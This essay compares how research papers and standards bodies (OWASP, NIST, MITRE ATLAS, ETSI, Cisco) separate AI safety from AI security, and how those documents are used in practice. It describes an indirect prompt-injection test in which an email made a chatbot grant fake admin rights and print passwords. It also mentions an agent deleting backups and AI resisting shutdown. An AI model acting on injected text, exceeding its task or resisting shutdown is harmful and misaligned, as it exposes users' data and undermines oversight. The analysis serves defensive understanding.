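Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, while someone extracting private records from a model's training data is a security failure. Testers who check a chatbot for offensive answers are usually doing safety work, and those who try to steal patient records through it are doing security work.

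A security failure can lead to a safety failure, so safety often depends on good security. If an attacker poisons the model that steers a car and the car injures a pedestrian, the attack is a security failure, but the injury is the kind of harm that safety work tries to prevent.

Other industries separated safety from security long before AI. In aviation, safety staff enforce maintenance standards and flying procedures, while security staff screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors. Nuclear negotiators also handled the two separately. The United States could share accident-prevention methods fairly freely, but sharing information about guarding a plant might expose weaknesses in its own defences. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), which made them harder to separate in negotiations. Qi and colleagues warn that governments could misunderstand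 each other in the same way if one includes attacks in "AI safety" and another does not.

AI researchers never agreed on how to divide safety from security. In an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues included many security problems within safety, while some security specialists see safety as part of security. US funders kept the two apart. The National Science Foundation excluded defence against adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems, while the military research agency DARPA funded that work under a separate programme.

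### Likely failures and worst cases

Safety and security teams also tend to reason differently about risk. A safety team can often collect data on how a system fails in ordinary use and try to make the average harm small. A security team faces somebody who is looking for the worst failure and will change tactics when a defence appears. If θ stands for the model's settings, x for an input and L for the harm that results, the two aims are:

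- Safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over the inputs that people normally send.
- Security: choose θ to minimise the largest L(θ, x) that an attacker can cause with any input available to them.

Suppose one question in a million makes a medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. If patients ask 100,000 questions a day, this will happen about once every ten days. An attacker who discovers the wording can make it happen every time.

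A measure can fail as security and still be worth having. Security researchers tend to lose confidence in a defence once one attack gets past it. But Qi and colleagues cite work in which a defence that attackers could bypass still helped image classifiers cope with ordinary distortions. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of harmful answers may protect most users, even if a determined attacker can get past it.

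The same difference explains part of the argument over jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research often point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are naive and impractical. If so, the jailbreak does little safety harm, but it is still a security failure because an attacker got past a guardrail the developer built to stop such answers. Qi and colleagues think jailbreaks are worth studying even while the answers are useless, since developers will need guardrails that hold when models are more capable. That is a good argument for research, but a company deciding which flaw to fix first also has to consider how much harm the answers could do today.

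Organisations that think mainly about safety can overlook attackers. US rules already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues counted words in Meta's report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. This count is weaker evidence, because a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety.

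### Where each body drew the line

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from its general framework, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics. The framework refers organisations to practice in fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security.

NIST also kept security and safety apart in the Generative AI Profile. Information security is one of the 12 risks, while false answers and excessive trust in a system come under other headings. NIST links the risk that AI will help someone make a chemical or biological weapon to the characteristic "safe" but not to "secure and resilient", even though the person making the weapon is malicious. NIST seems to have classified this risk by who would be harmed rather than by whether anyone intended the harm.

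NIST also left out some safety concerns. It limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". This allowed it to omit the long-term dangers that many safety researchers care about most, such as a system that prevents its operators from shutting it down or seeks power to complete a task. Qi and colleagues also called these risks speculative, but thought they showed why operators should consider whether they can keep control of a system before giving it more autonomy.

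NIST had a reasonable case for the exclusion, since it was writing to a deadline and could hardly have recommended tested measures against behaviour that nobody had measured. But it did not hold every risk to that standard. In its discussion of weapons, NIST began with what generative AI may do "in the future", then cited research in which LLMs gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine does, and recommended monitoring anyway. It could likewise have asked developers to watch for early signs of loss of control and report them. NIST said that future updates might add risks, and it is now revising the underlying framework.

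ETSI drew a narrower boundary, treating AI security as part of cybersecurity. Its standard, like the British code, leaves out ethics, bias and safety. Every technique in MITRE's ATLAS is something an adversary does. Members of the CVE AI Working Group were unsure whether a bad answer could be a vulnerability. OWASP's volunteers, by contrast, put a risk that needs no attacker on a list of security risks.

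### Is misinformation a security risk?

OWASP's *LLM09* was called Overreliance in 2023 and Misinformation in the 2025 edition. Two of the four scenarios in the 2023 entry involve a malicious person. In one, someone feeds misleading material to a news organisation's LLM, and in the other, a programmer installs a malicious package because a model recommended a name it had made up. The remaining two scenarios, in which a model plagiarises and a development team accepts insecure code, have no attacker.

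The volunteers debated the entry in 2024. One proposal in OWASP's June newsletter was to rewrite it, because overreliance does not cause hallucination "or vice versa", and to give hallucination its own entry. The newsletter grouped this with other proposals under "Alignment, Safety & Trust", including one about answers that conflict with an organisation's values. A month later OWASP described the new edition as covering the operator's security, the user's safety and the user's trust, so the volunteers had decided to go beyond security before they wrote the final text.

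Harang thought they had gone too far, writing in the January 2025 review that misinformation was "not really strictly a security issue". In Harang's view, developers needed to know about it and to educate the people who would rely on their products, but a list of security risks was the wrong place to tell them. Harang did not object to the entry's content and suggested that readers skim it.

The remedies in OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* support Harang's view. Of its eight recommendations, only secure coding is plainly a security team's job. The other seven are retrieving information from trusted sources, further training of the model, human fact-checking, automatic validation of important answers, clear warnings, better interfaces and education for users. The entry also takes one of only ten places on the list, which could have gone to a risk that a security team could do more about.

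OWASP's defence of the entry predates Harang's review. In 2023, Infosecurity Magazine observed that Excessive Agency and Overreliance could sound more like psychological biases than technical flaws. Wilson replied that they become relevant threats because LLMs are based on human language. His reply helps explain why people believe a model's mistakes, but not why those mistakes are a security matter.

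The 2025 entry makes a better case. OWASP calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" that can lead to security breaches, legal liability and reputational damage. Its first scenario again concerns malicious packages published under invented names. In the second, a company offers a medical chatbot without ensuring it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP describes this as a "safety and security breakdown" that needed no malicious attacker. It also cites a real case in which Air Canada was held liable after its chatbot misinformed travellers.

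Harang is right about the classification. The package scenario is clearly about security, but it would fit equally well under Supply Chain. The medical scenario is serious, but nobody gains access to anything and no protection fails. If a lawsuit and lost money were enough to make something a security problem, almost any badly made product would be one.

OWASP has a stronger argument when it appeals to its readers' needs. The volunteers meant the list for developers who want to know which risks to worry about when deploying an application that uses an LLM. For those developers, false answers belong near the top whether they are classed as security or safety, and the list's title, Top 10 for LLM Applications, does not contain the word "security". The entry on false answers is more of a problem for a company that gives the whole list to its security team and assumes the team can fix all ten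 risks.

OWASP kept Misinformation in the 2026 edition and moved it up to seventh, partly because it ranked higher in incident data than in the vote. The boundary between security and safety is also harder to draw when a model's answer leads directly to an action. In Invicti's example, an assistant checking a company's code reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer loses three hours as a result. A similar mistake by an agent that can change live systems could do much more damage.

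### The institutes that changed their names

Governments had to decide where to draw the line between AI security and AI safety when they set up institutes to test advanced AI. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States put its own at NIST to continue work that began with President Biden's executive order.

People disagreed from the start about what the American institute should cover. Qi and colleagues describe a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee at which some participants worried about expanding the definition of AI safety. Others answered that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a broad scope. Qi and colleagues were concerned that if researchers ask for rules on "AI safety" and assume these will cover attacks, officials who use the term more narrowly may leave attacks out.

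Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and said the institute would not concentrate on free speech or bias.

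The institute used "security" mainly to mean protecting the public from people who misuse AI, whereas ETSI's standard uses it to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. The British government used both meanings within two weeks, since it had published its code on the cybersecurity of AI on 31 January. By Qi and colleagues' definitions, much of the renamed institute's work was still about safety, because it dealt with harm to the outside world. The institute also kept some research unrelated to crime. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

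The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and stayed within NIST. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models, but would concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained two tasks with a more political purpose, looking for back doors and foreign influence in other countries' AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that it considered burdensome.

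The emphasis on demonstrable risks resembles the limit that NIST had set in its profile a year earlier, under a different president. The centre still studied accidents under its new name. Its January 2026 request for comments on the security of AI agents covered models that pursue the wrong objective without any hostile input. Many researchers would call that a safety problem, but the centre described it as a possible threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems.

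### Separate fields or one framework?

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want a clearer separation between the fields, based on intention. Safety deals with unintended harm, and security with deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. An LLM that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while one that writes malicious code because of an attacker's prompt injection has a security problem. Lin, Sun and Shroff object to the broad usage in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use of AI as a safety risk.

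Lin and colleagues mainly argue that accidental and deliberate threats need different tools. When Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his result differs, he knows that noise has changed the text. A checksum does not protect against Eve, an attacker who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs a message authentication code to detect Eve's changes, because calculating the code requires a secret key that only she and Bob have. Lin and colleagues think that confusing the two threats leads funders, regulators and engineers to choose the wrong kind of protection.

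The example is good, but it also shows that the tools overlap. Bob's authentication code would also detect accidental noise, because any change to the message makes the check fail. Lin and colleagues accept that the fields depend on each other. For instance, an attacker can exploit a known bias, and fixing one problem may create another. They want separate definitions but call for an integrated approach to managing the risks.

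The definitions leave out an important case, in which a criminal asks a model for malicious code in plain words and gets it. This falls outside their definition of safety because the harm is intended, and outside their definition of security because nobody has attacked the model. Lin and colleagues place misuse where the two fields meet. The British institute does much of its work there, so an organisation that divided its staff strictly by these definitions could leave no one responsible for one of the main risks of generative AI.

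Cisco took the opposite approach in December 2025 and put both fields into one framework. Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their availability and integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. The framework catalogues 19 attack objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and lists 25 categories of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm and unauthorised legal advice.

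They combined AI security and AI safety because a single attack can involve both. For example, someone may use prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data at the same time. With a list of jailbreaks and a list of harmful content, a company can test whether each kind of jailbreak produces each kind of content, which is a practical improvement on having separate teams study jailbreaks and hate speech.

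Cisco's framework combines security and safety less neatly than it appears to. It defines an objective as an attacker's goal, but one of its 19 objectives is "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content". All 25 content categories appear under that objective as subtechniques, making up more than a fifth of the framework's 112. The framework therefore lists hallucination as a way of carrying out an attack, although Chang and colleagues say elsewhere that harmful content need not result from an attack. They also give OWASP a "No" for content safety in their comparison of frameworks. "Partial" would have been fairer, because misinformation is one of Cisco's own content categories and has an entry on OWASP's list.

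### An agent that does damage without an attacker

An accident involving an agent is a hard test for both approaches. A company might ask an agent to reduce its cloud storage bill and give it permission to delete files, which the task requires. The agent then deletes old backups that include the only copy of some customers' records. The bill goes down as requested, and nobody has tricked the agent or broken into anything.

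Qi and colleagues would call this a side effect, where a system achieves its objective but causes harm along the way, and they treat side effects as a safety problem. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety covers it too. But security teams already know some of the best protections, such as limiting which folders the agent can change. A company that gave the problem to a safety team because there was no attacker would still need its security team to set the permissions.

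The accident also fits Cisco's definition of safety, since the agent did not behave reliably, but it is much harder to place in the framework itself. The catalogue of attacks describes what someone with a malicious goal might do. The list of harmful content covers what a system produces, and this agent produced nothing offensive or false. The nearest entry is probably "Insufficient Access Controls", which Cisco lists under an attacker's attempt to gain privileges. Chang and colleagues planned to add a separate taxonomy for agents soon afterwards.

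The standards bodies' documents vary just as much.

| Document | Does it cover the accident? | Most relevant part |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 list | Yes | Excessive Agency, which applies whatever caused the model to malfunction |
| MITRE ATLAS | No, because its techniques need an adversary | Mitigations that limit an agent's permissions |
| CWE | Possibly | CWE-1426, if the application failed to check the model's output against its own rules |
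| CVE | Probably not, unless a product broke a security guarantee | None |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | No, because it covers only deliberate attacks | None |
| NIST's framework and Generative AI Profile | Only in general terms | Criteria for switching a system off |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Partly | Limits on permissions, and logs of what the system did |

OWASP's volunteers did best because their Excessive Agency entry covers harm that does not require an attacker. A developer who followed their advice would have made the agent ask a person before deleting anything important. OWASP has since gone further with a separate list for agents, which includes "rogue agents", according to Real Python. In the press release for that list, Wilson said the team had expanded its guidance to cover how agentic systems "behave, interact, and make decisions".

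Some protections against attackers would not have helped. One mitigation in ATLAS is to ask the user for confirmation once untrusted text has reached the model, but this agent read no untrusted text, so it could have gone ahead without asking. ETSI's rule on permissions is stronger because it applies with or without an attacker. But the agent needed to delete files to do its job, and an auditor might accept a permission that also covered the backups. ETSI's vague logging requirement is enough here because investigators mainly need to know what the agent deleted and when.

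The most surprising gap is in NIST's profile, which covers safety as well as security. None of its 12 risks is about a system taking a damaging action while carrying out a legitimate task. The closest is Human-AI Configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much. NIST's advice to set criteria for switching a system off helps only if somebody notices the damage in time.

A company could find this kind of fault before launch by giving the agent hundreds of ordinary tasks in a copy of the company's systems and counting how often it destroys something valuable. A red team could spend the same time trying to hijack the agent and miss the fault, because it might never give the agent an ordinary task such as cutting storage costs.

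## Speed against rigor

A company worried about an agent deleting its backups could have read OWASP's advice on Excessive Agency in August 2023. ETSI's rule on permissions became part of a European Standard 28 months later. The table shows how many months, rounded, after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 each of the main documents appeared.

| Document | Published | Months after ChatGPT | Who decided | Evidence required | Next revision |
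|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, version 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | 8 | Volunteers, by vote | The voters' own judgement | Version 1.1 the same year; second edition after 15 months |
| MITRE ATLAS, generative AI update | 6 November 2023 | 11 | MITRE, working with Microsoft | A real attack or a demonstration | No editions; monthly releases by May 2026 |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks, first edition | January 2024 | 13 | Its authors, after public comment | Mainly published research | After 14 months |
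| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 26 July 2024 | 20 | NIST, after a working group and public comment | Some existing evidence of each risk | Apparently none by December 2026 |
| CWE-1427, on prompt injection | 19 November 2024 | 24 | MITRE, after comments from a working group | A type of mistake that MITRE could define and illustrate | No fixed date; MITRE can change it in any release of the list |
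| ETSI TS 104 223 | April 2025 | 28 | ETSI's committee on AI security | Agreement on the text | Became the EN after 8 months |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | 36 | National standards organisations, by vote | Agreement on the text | Apparently none by December 2026 |

The organisations started at different times, so the time each document took also matters. OWASP's volunteers published theirs within three months of the foundation's approval. NIST met its 270-day deadline for the profile, though its working group had started before the president set it. CWE-1427 appeared 20 months after the earliest submission, and ETSI's text took 25 months to develop from the British and American guidelines into the EN. OWASP published its second edition the day before MITRE published CWE-1427.

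The slower documents did not require stronger evidence of attacks. ATLAS was the second to appear and had the strictest rule, which was that someone had to have shown that an attack worked. ETSI's standard took the longest and did not require evidence that the attacks it covers had ever happened. Much of the extra time went into getting agreement, because a European Standard has to wait until national organisations accept the whole text, while MITRE can judge each technique separately and publish it when it is ready.

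### The case for publishing early

Developers were already putting LLMs into products in early 2023. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. If OWASP had waited for that data, developers would have spent those three years without the list.

Publishing early can also help produce the data, because researchers need agreed categories before they can count how often each kind of failure happens. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 cases, sorts them by OWASP's 2025 categories and by those of NIST and ATLAS.

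An early document can improve as people learn more. OWASP's volunteers corrected their definition of Insecure Output Handling within months. Wilson recalled that when the list first appeared, prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, a flaw that careful developers could largely avoid. He told ReversingLabs that people now consider prompt injection as unavoidable as death and taxes. In the 2026 edition, OWASP tells developers to assume that somebody will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks. MITRE took longer over CWE-1427, but its title still suggests that developers can make hostile text harmless.

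### The case for waiting

Mistakes in a popular document spread quickly. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in the first 48 hours, and a later correction won't reach everyone who downloaded it. Readers may also use a document while it is still a draft. The US health department referred to a draft of the first list, and OWASP merged two of that draft's entries soon afterwards.

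Even changes that improve a framework can cause problems. Many companies connect OWASP's risks to their own tests and controls with a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so a number can refer to a different risk when the ranking changes. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, became Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is now Unbounded Consumption. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, warns that security questionnaires based on the 2025 numbers no longer point to the right risks. For example, a bank that asks a supplier about "LLM06" to find out what an agent is allowed to do may get an answer about spending limits instead.

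Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to check the text. OWASP's second edition took more than a year and still recommended federated learning as a way to test a model. ETSI's text still had wrong cross-references after going through a committee and a vote across more than 30 countries. Harang, working alone, found serious faults in OWASP's second edition less than two months after it appeared. A short review by a few specialists before publication might have removed more errors than another year of voting.

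### OWASP compares its vote with the record

OWASP's 2026 edition offers the best available test of whether a quick vote by experts gives a sensible ranking. The project leads collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, and built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a type of risk. According to Wilson's account in ReversingLabs, 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14 per cent, did not count towards the ranking.

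OWASP calls all of these records incidents, but an entry in a vulnerability database usually means that someone found a flaw, whether or not an attacker used it, while an entry in a harm database means that something went wrong, possibly without any attacker. A ranking based on the combined total therefore depends partly on how many records came from each kind of database. False answers, for example, are rare in vulnerability databases because many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers don't treat them as vulnerabilities. If OWASP had added a few thousand more vulnerability records, misinformation would probably have ranked lower, even though models were making just as many mistakes.

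The vote made up three-quarters of each entry's final score and the records one-quarter. The project leads explained that they did not want one unusual year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners. They thought a one-quarter weight was enough to move an entry when the vote and the records differed widely.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What influenced its position or changed its scope |
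|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | First in the vote, but outside the top ten by records alone |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Vote and records agreed closely |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Vote and records both supported a higher place |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Now covers a model file that is not what its publisher claims |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Now covers further training that removes a model's safety behaviour |
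| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | More concern about attackers who run up large bills cheaply |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the records |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Formerly System Prompt Leakage, with a wider scope |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Much the same scope as before |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Other risks became more urgent, although its scope grew |

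Prompt injection's first place depends heavily on the weights. If the project leads had averaged ranks, with lower scores being better, an entry that was first in the vote and eleventh in the records would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. It would have lost to an entry that was second in both, which would have scored 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure was probably close to second in both, yet it finished behind prompt injection. The project leads therefore probably combined scores instead of ranks, which would let a very large lead in the vote make up for a poor result in the records.

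On a common scale, prompt injection could stay ahead only if its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit in the records. With equal weights, its lead would have had to be larger than the whole deficit. The result would be easier to trust if the project leads had chosen the weights before they saw which entries would benefit, but Wilson doesn't say whether they did.

The vote and the records disagreed most about misinformation. Mend.io (2026), an application security company, suggests in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that voters think mainly about attackers, while the records include many failures that involved no attacker. This explanation is convincing because security specialists spend much of their time on attacks. Mend.io goes too far when it adds that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, since OWASP counted records without adding up losses, and a thousand wrong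 answers may cost less than one stolen customer database.

The project leads also believe they now have evidence for their main advice, which is to limit the damage when someone fools a model. Excessive Agency ranked high in both the vote and the records, which suggests that agents' actions are causing real problems. But to show that limits on permissions reduce the damage, OWASP would have to compare companies that use them with companies that don't. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes the entry's ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, so strict limits could make it less secure. OWASP's data is also not enough to determine whether he is right.

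### Why were there so few prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the small number of recorded prompt injections to good defences, and calls this a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the project leads, who write that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti accepts this explanation and tells its readers that low counts mean the defences are working.

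The explanation is plausible. A company may filter suspicious input, or ask users to confirm an agent's actions, as Zapier did. An injection that gets past the filter may do no harm, and nobody will report it. Serious incidents may therefore be rare because these defenses work, and it would be foolish to remove them because incidents are rare.

But that explanation fits badly with other reports from OWASP and elsewhere. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The Invicti post that credits the defences also describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended way in. The exercises in ATLAS show that researchers keep succeeding when they attempt injections. Security teams also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet OWASP found plenty of leaks in the records. The project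 leads would need to explain why good defences keep injections out of the records but not leaks.

Several other causes could produce the same low count. Companies may keep quiet about attacks or not notice them. If a hijacked assistant forwards an email, the log may show an ordinary message sent from an employee's account. Few laws force companies to report such a case. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours about a flaw that attackers are exploiting, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. But as Constantin (2026) points out, the law covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. It covers a flaw in a mail program, but a bank that gives its own agent too much access may have nothing to report.

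The databases may also explain the shortage, since most of them record faults in software. Many injections against hosted chatbots never get a CVE number. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned LLM components, published between January 2025 and January 2026. The researchers labelled 100 of them using OWASP's 2025 list. Most described familiar coding mistakes, and prompt injection and supply chain risks were underrepresented. The researchers labelled the advisories by hand, so errors by OWASP's classifiers cannot explain the shortage in this sample. Strong defences may not explain it either, because GitHub hosts many small projects that have no security team.

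Classifier errors could still have made OWASP's figure too low. One attack often involves several risks, and a report may describe only the damage. Eric (2026), a blogger on the Taiwanese site iT 邦幫忙, describes a diagram in the new edition that sorts the ten risks into ways into a system, amplifiers that worsen an attack, and final effects. Excessive Agency is usually an amplifier. If a planted email makes an agent delete files, a classifier could reasonably file the case under Excessive Agency and miss the injection that started it. It could also confuse indirect injection with poisoning, since Harang thought OWASP's own volunteers had partly mixed them up. Even a 5 per cent error rate would misplace about 330 of the 6,639 records, which might be enough to move a small category several ranks.

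Finally, criminals may seldom use prompt injection because they already have stolen passwords and phishing emails, which work well and don't require knowing how a particular assistant reads its input. None of the first 18 real incidents in ATLAS involved a successful indirect injection, but that would also be true if victims weren't reporting them.

Each cause should leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What investigators should find if it is the main one |
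|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many attempts but few successes in companies' logs, and far more successes where defences are weak |
| Silence or failure to notice | A much larger share of injections in confidential reports and forensic investigations than in public records |
| Databases built for software flaws | More injections in the investigators' full reports than in the short vulnerability records of the same cases |
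| Classifier error | Injections filed under other headings when people reread a random sample |
| Few attackers trying | Few attempts in the logs, even against poorly defended systems |

OWASP could check for classifier error now. If people reread 500 records from other categories and found that 15 began with an injection, this would suggest roughly 200 missed cases in the whole collection. To find out how often attackers try, researchers could put poorly defended email assistants online with fake mailboxes and count the malicious messages that arrive. A high count would make the last explanation in the table unlikely. The researchers could also compare how often attacks succeed against these assistants and against well-defended ones.

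Several of these causes are probably at work, and OWASP has not shown that defences matter most. It can still justify ranking prompt injection first, even if attacks are rare so far, because no complete fix exists and the possible damage grows as companies give models more tools. But a company that believes the low count proves its defences work may stop looking for attacks it has missed.

### Ways to publish quickly and still correct mistakes

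OWASP puts a year in each identifier so readers can distinguish LLM06:2025 from LLM06:2026. This works only if people write the year and know which edition is current. On 5 August 2026, two days after OWASP posted the new edition, its main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, and Eric found the same a week later. The new edition's cover gave 4 August as the publication date, but by then OWASP had changed the date in the document to "to be determined".

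OWASP reduced the disruption in 2026 by keeping the same ten categories and fitting new attacks into them. It also moved its references to other frameworks into a single appendix. According to Invicti, the appendix maps the ten risks to nine frameworks and lists the version used for each. Readers can see what OWASP compared, but the comparison will become outdated as the other frameworks change.

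A simpler solution would be for OWASP to give each risk a permanent identifier and publish its rank separately. MITRE and NIST already use identifiers that do not depend on rank. Prompt injection could keep the same number whatever its rank, and companies would have to update their crosswalks only when OWASP changed what an entry meant.

MITRE avoids large revisions to its ATLAS catalogue by releasing small ones often. ATLAS does not rank its techniques, so adding one does not move the others. The grades MITRE introduced in 2025 also let it include an attack that has worked only in a laboratory while warning readers that the evidence is limited. This is probably the best compromise any of these organisations has found, because readers get the information early and can see how far to trust it. However, the catalogue changes every month, so a company that follows it has to keep checking whether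 its defences still cover the list.

Formal standards cannot change that often, so some organisations draft text before the formal process begins. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, which has supplied text for ISO/IEC 27090, had grown to 384 pages by 2026. Its volunteers can revise their advice whenever they learn something, and the formal bodies decide which parts are settled enough to become requirements.

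NIST began a similar experiment in 2025 with its "zero drafts" pilot. NIST collects suggestions from anyone, writes a preliminary standard and offers it to a formal standards organisation, whose members can change the text and put it through their usual approval process. NIST hopes that this will speed up the work and involve people who cannot commit to years of committee meetings. The first topics included documentation for models and datasets, and methods of testing AI, but not attacks such as prompt injection.

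ETSI's experience suggests that the approach can save time, since its committee turned the finished British code into a Technical Specification in less than three months. But the requirements barely changed, either then or in the later vote. If zero drafts also change little, early commenters will have far more influence than those who vote at the end, and NIST will need to find most of the mistakes before it hands over the text.

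## Effects on industry practice

There is plenty of evidence that people cite these documents, and toolmakers and a few lawmakers have built them into their own work. The evidence that companies protect their AI systems differently as a result is much weaker. An official can cite a document without following its advice, and a company can buy a scanner that uses OWASP's categories without fixing anything it finds.

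### Official references

Government officials began citing OWASP's list before it was finished. The US Department of Health and Human Services referred to version 0.5, a draft less than two weeks old, in a briefing on 13 July 2023. Infosecurity Magazine reported that US intelligence services mentioned the list in a research project on LLMs one day after the launch of version 1.0.

A citation of this kind may have little effect. The agenda that the American Hospital Association posted as *HC3 TLP Clear Threat Briefing* (2023) included the history of AI, its place in popular culture, phishing and malware. The briefing aimed to help health organisations stay secure against "AI-enhanced cyberthreats". Most of this concerned attackers who use AI, whereas OWASP wrote its list for developers who build LLMs into their products. A hospital's security staff could have learned from the briefing that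 the list existed, but they mainly needed advice on defending against attackers who use AI.

Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that the list should become a foundation for other standards bodies and regulators. This has happened only in part. MITRE cites OWASP's entry on prompt injection in CWE-1427, but ETSI left the list out of its European Standard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD's page, *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, describes the list as an informational resource that imposes no rules or certification, and the OECD states that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools in the catalogue. The page invites users to describe how they have applied the list but shows no examples.

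### Codes in testing tools

Toolmakers use the documents more directly, by attaching OWASP or ATLAS codes to the flaws their products find. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) describes a web tool that guides an auditor through a six-step assessment, from defining its scope to recommending repairs. The tool builds a checklist from OWASP's list and ATLAS to suit the type of model. The paper recommends Garak, a scanner that NVIDIA publishes on GitHub, for testing a model with known jailbreaks.

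They tested the method on a chatbot they had built with Llama-3-8b to answer product questions and read customer emails for a fictional company. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and two reviewers judged the answers. In one attack, an email that looked like an ordinary complaint contained pieces of a malicious instruction. The chatbot followed the instruction, said the customer now had administrator rights and printed a list of users and passwords. The auditors recorded this as "OWASP LLM01: Prompt Injection, Indirect Variant".

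A developer can use the OWASP code to look up the problem, and a manager can use it to group results from several tools. The code does not show how serious the problem is. To measure severity, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiplied a likelihood of 4 by an impact of 5, both out of 5, and rated the score of 20 as critical. They then stripped markup from the emails and enclosed each one in tags that marked it as email text. The share of attacks that worked fell from 80 to 15 per cent. The risk score fell to 10, or medium, while the correct OWASP code remained LLM01.

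Even 15 per cent is high when an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 80 per cent (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and this was a small test of one model, but the calculation shows why a customer needs more than a supplier's statement that it has tested for LLM01.

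Success rates are also hard to compare between products. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), by Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari of the technology company Infosys, warns that a rate applies to one test session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. The paper recommends repeating the tests to get an approximate benchmark. The test prompts also have to suit the application, since a banking chatbot might resist attacks unrelated to banking and still give away account details. Two suppliers can therefore report the same code and the same success rate for products that differ greatly in security.

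### Crosswalks and the AI Controls Matrix

One customer may ask a company about the risks OWASP lists, and another may ask about NIST's framework. With a crosswalk, the company can look up which entries correspond and reuse its evidence. Besides the appendix to its 2026 list, OWASP has published a GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk, which connects its guidance to established frameworks for security, risk and compliance.

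Two entries matched in a crosswalk may still require different things. OWASP's Excessive Agency and ETSI's rule on permissions are a reasonable match, because both organizations tell developers to limit what a system can do. OWASP also advises having a person approve important actions, which ETSI's rule does not require. A company that limited its email assistant's permissions could satisfy ETSI's rule and still let the assistant send messages that nobody had read. If its staff then used the crosswalk to mark Excessive Agency complete, they would overlook the missing approval step.

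In July 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, published its AI Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet that lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas and maps them to documents such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The matrix also assigns responsibility for each control among companies such as the cloud provider, the model's developer and the application's developer. The British and American guidelines of 2023 had left this division unclear.

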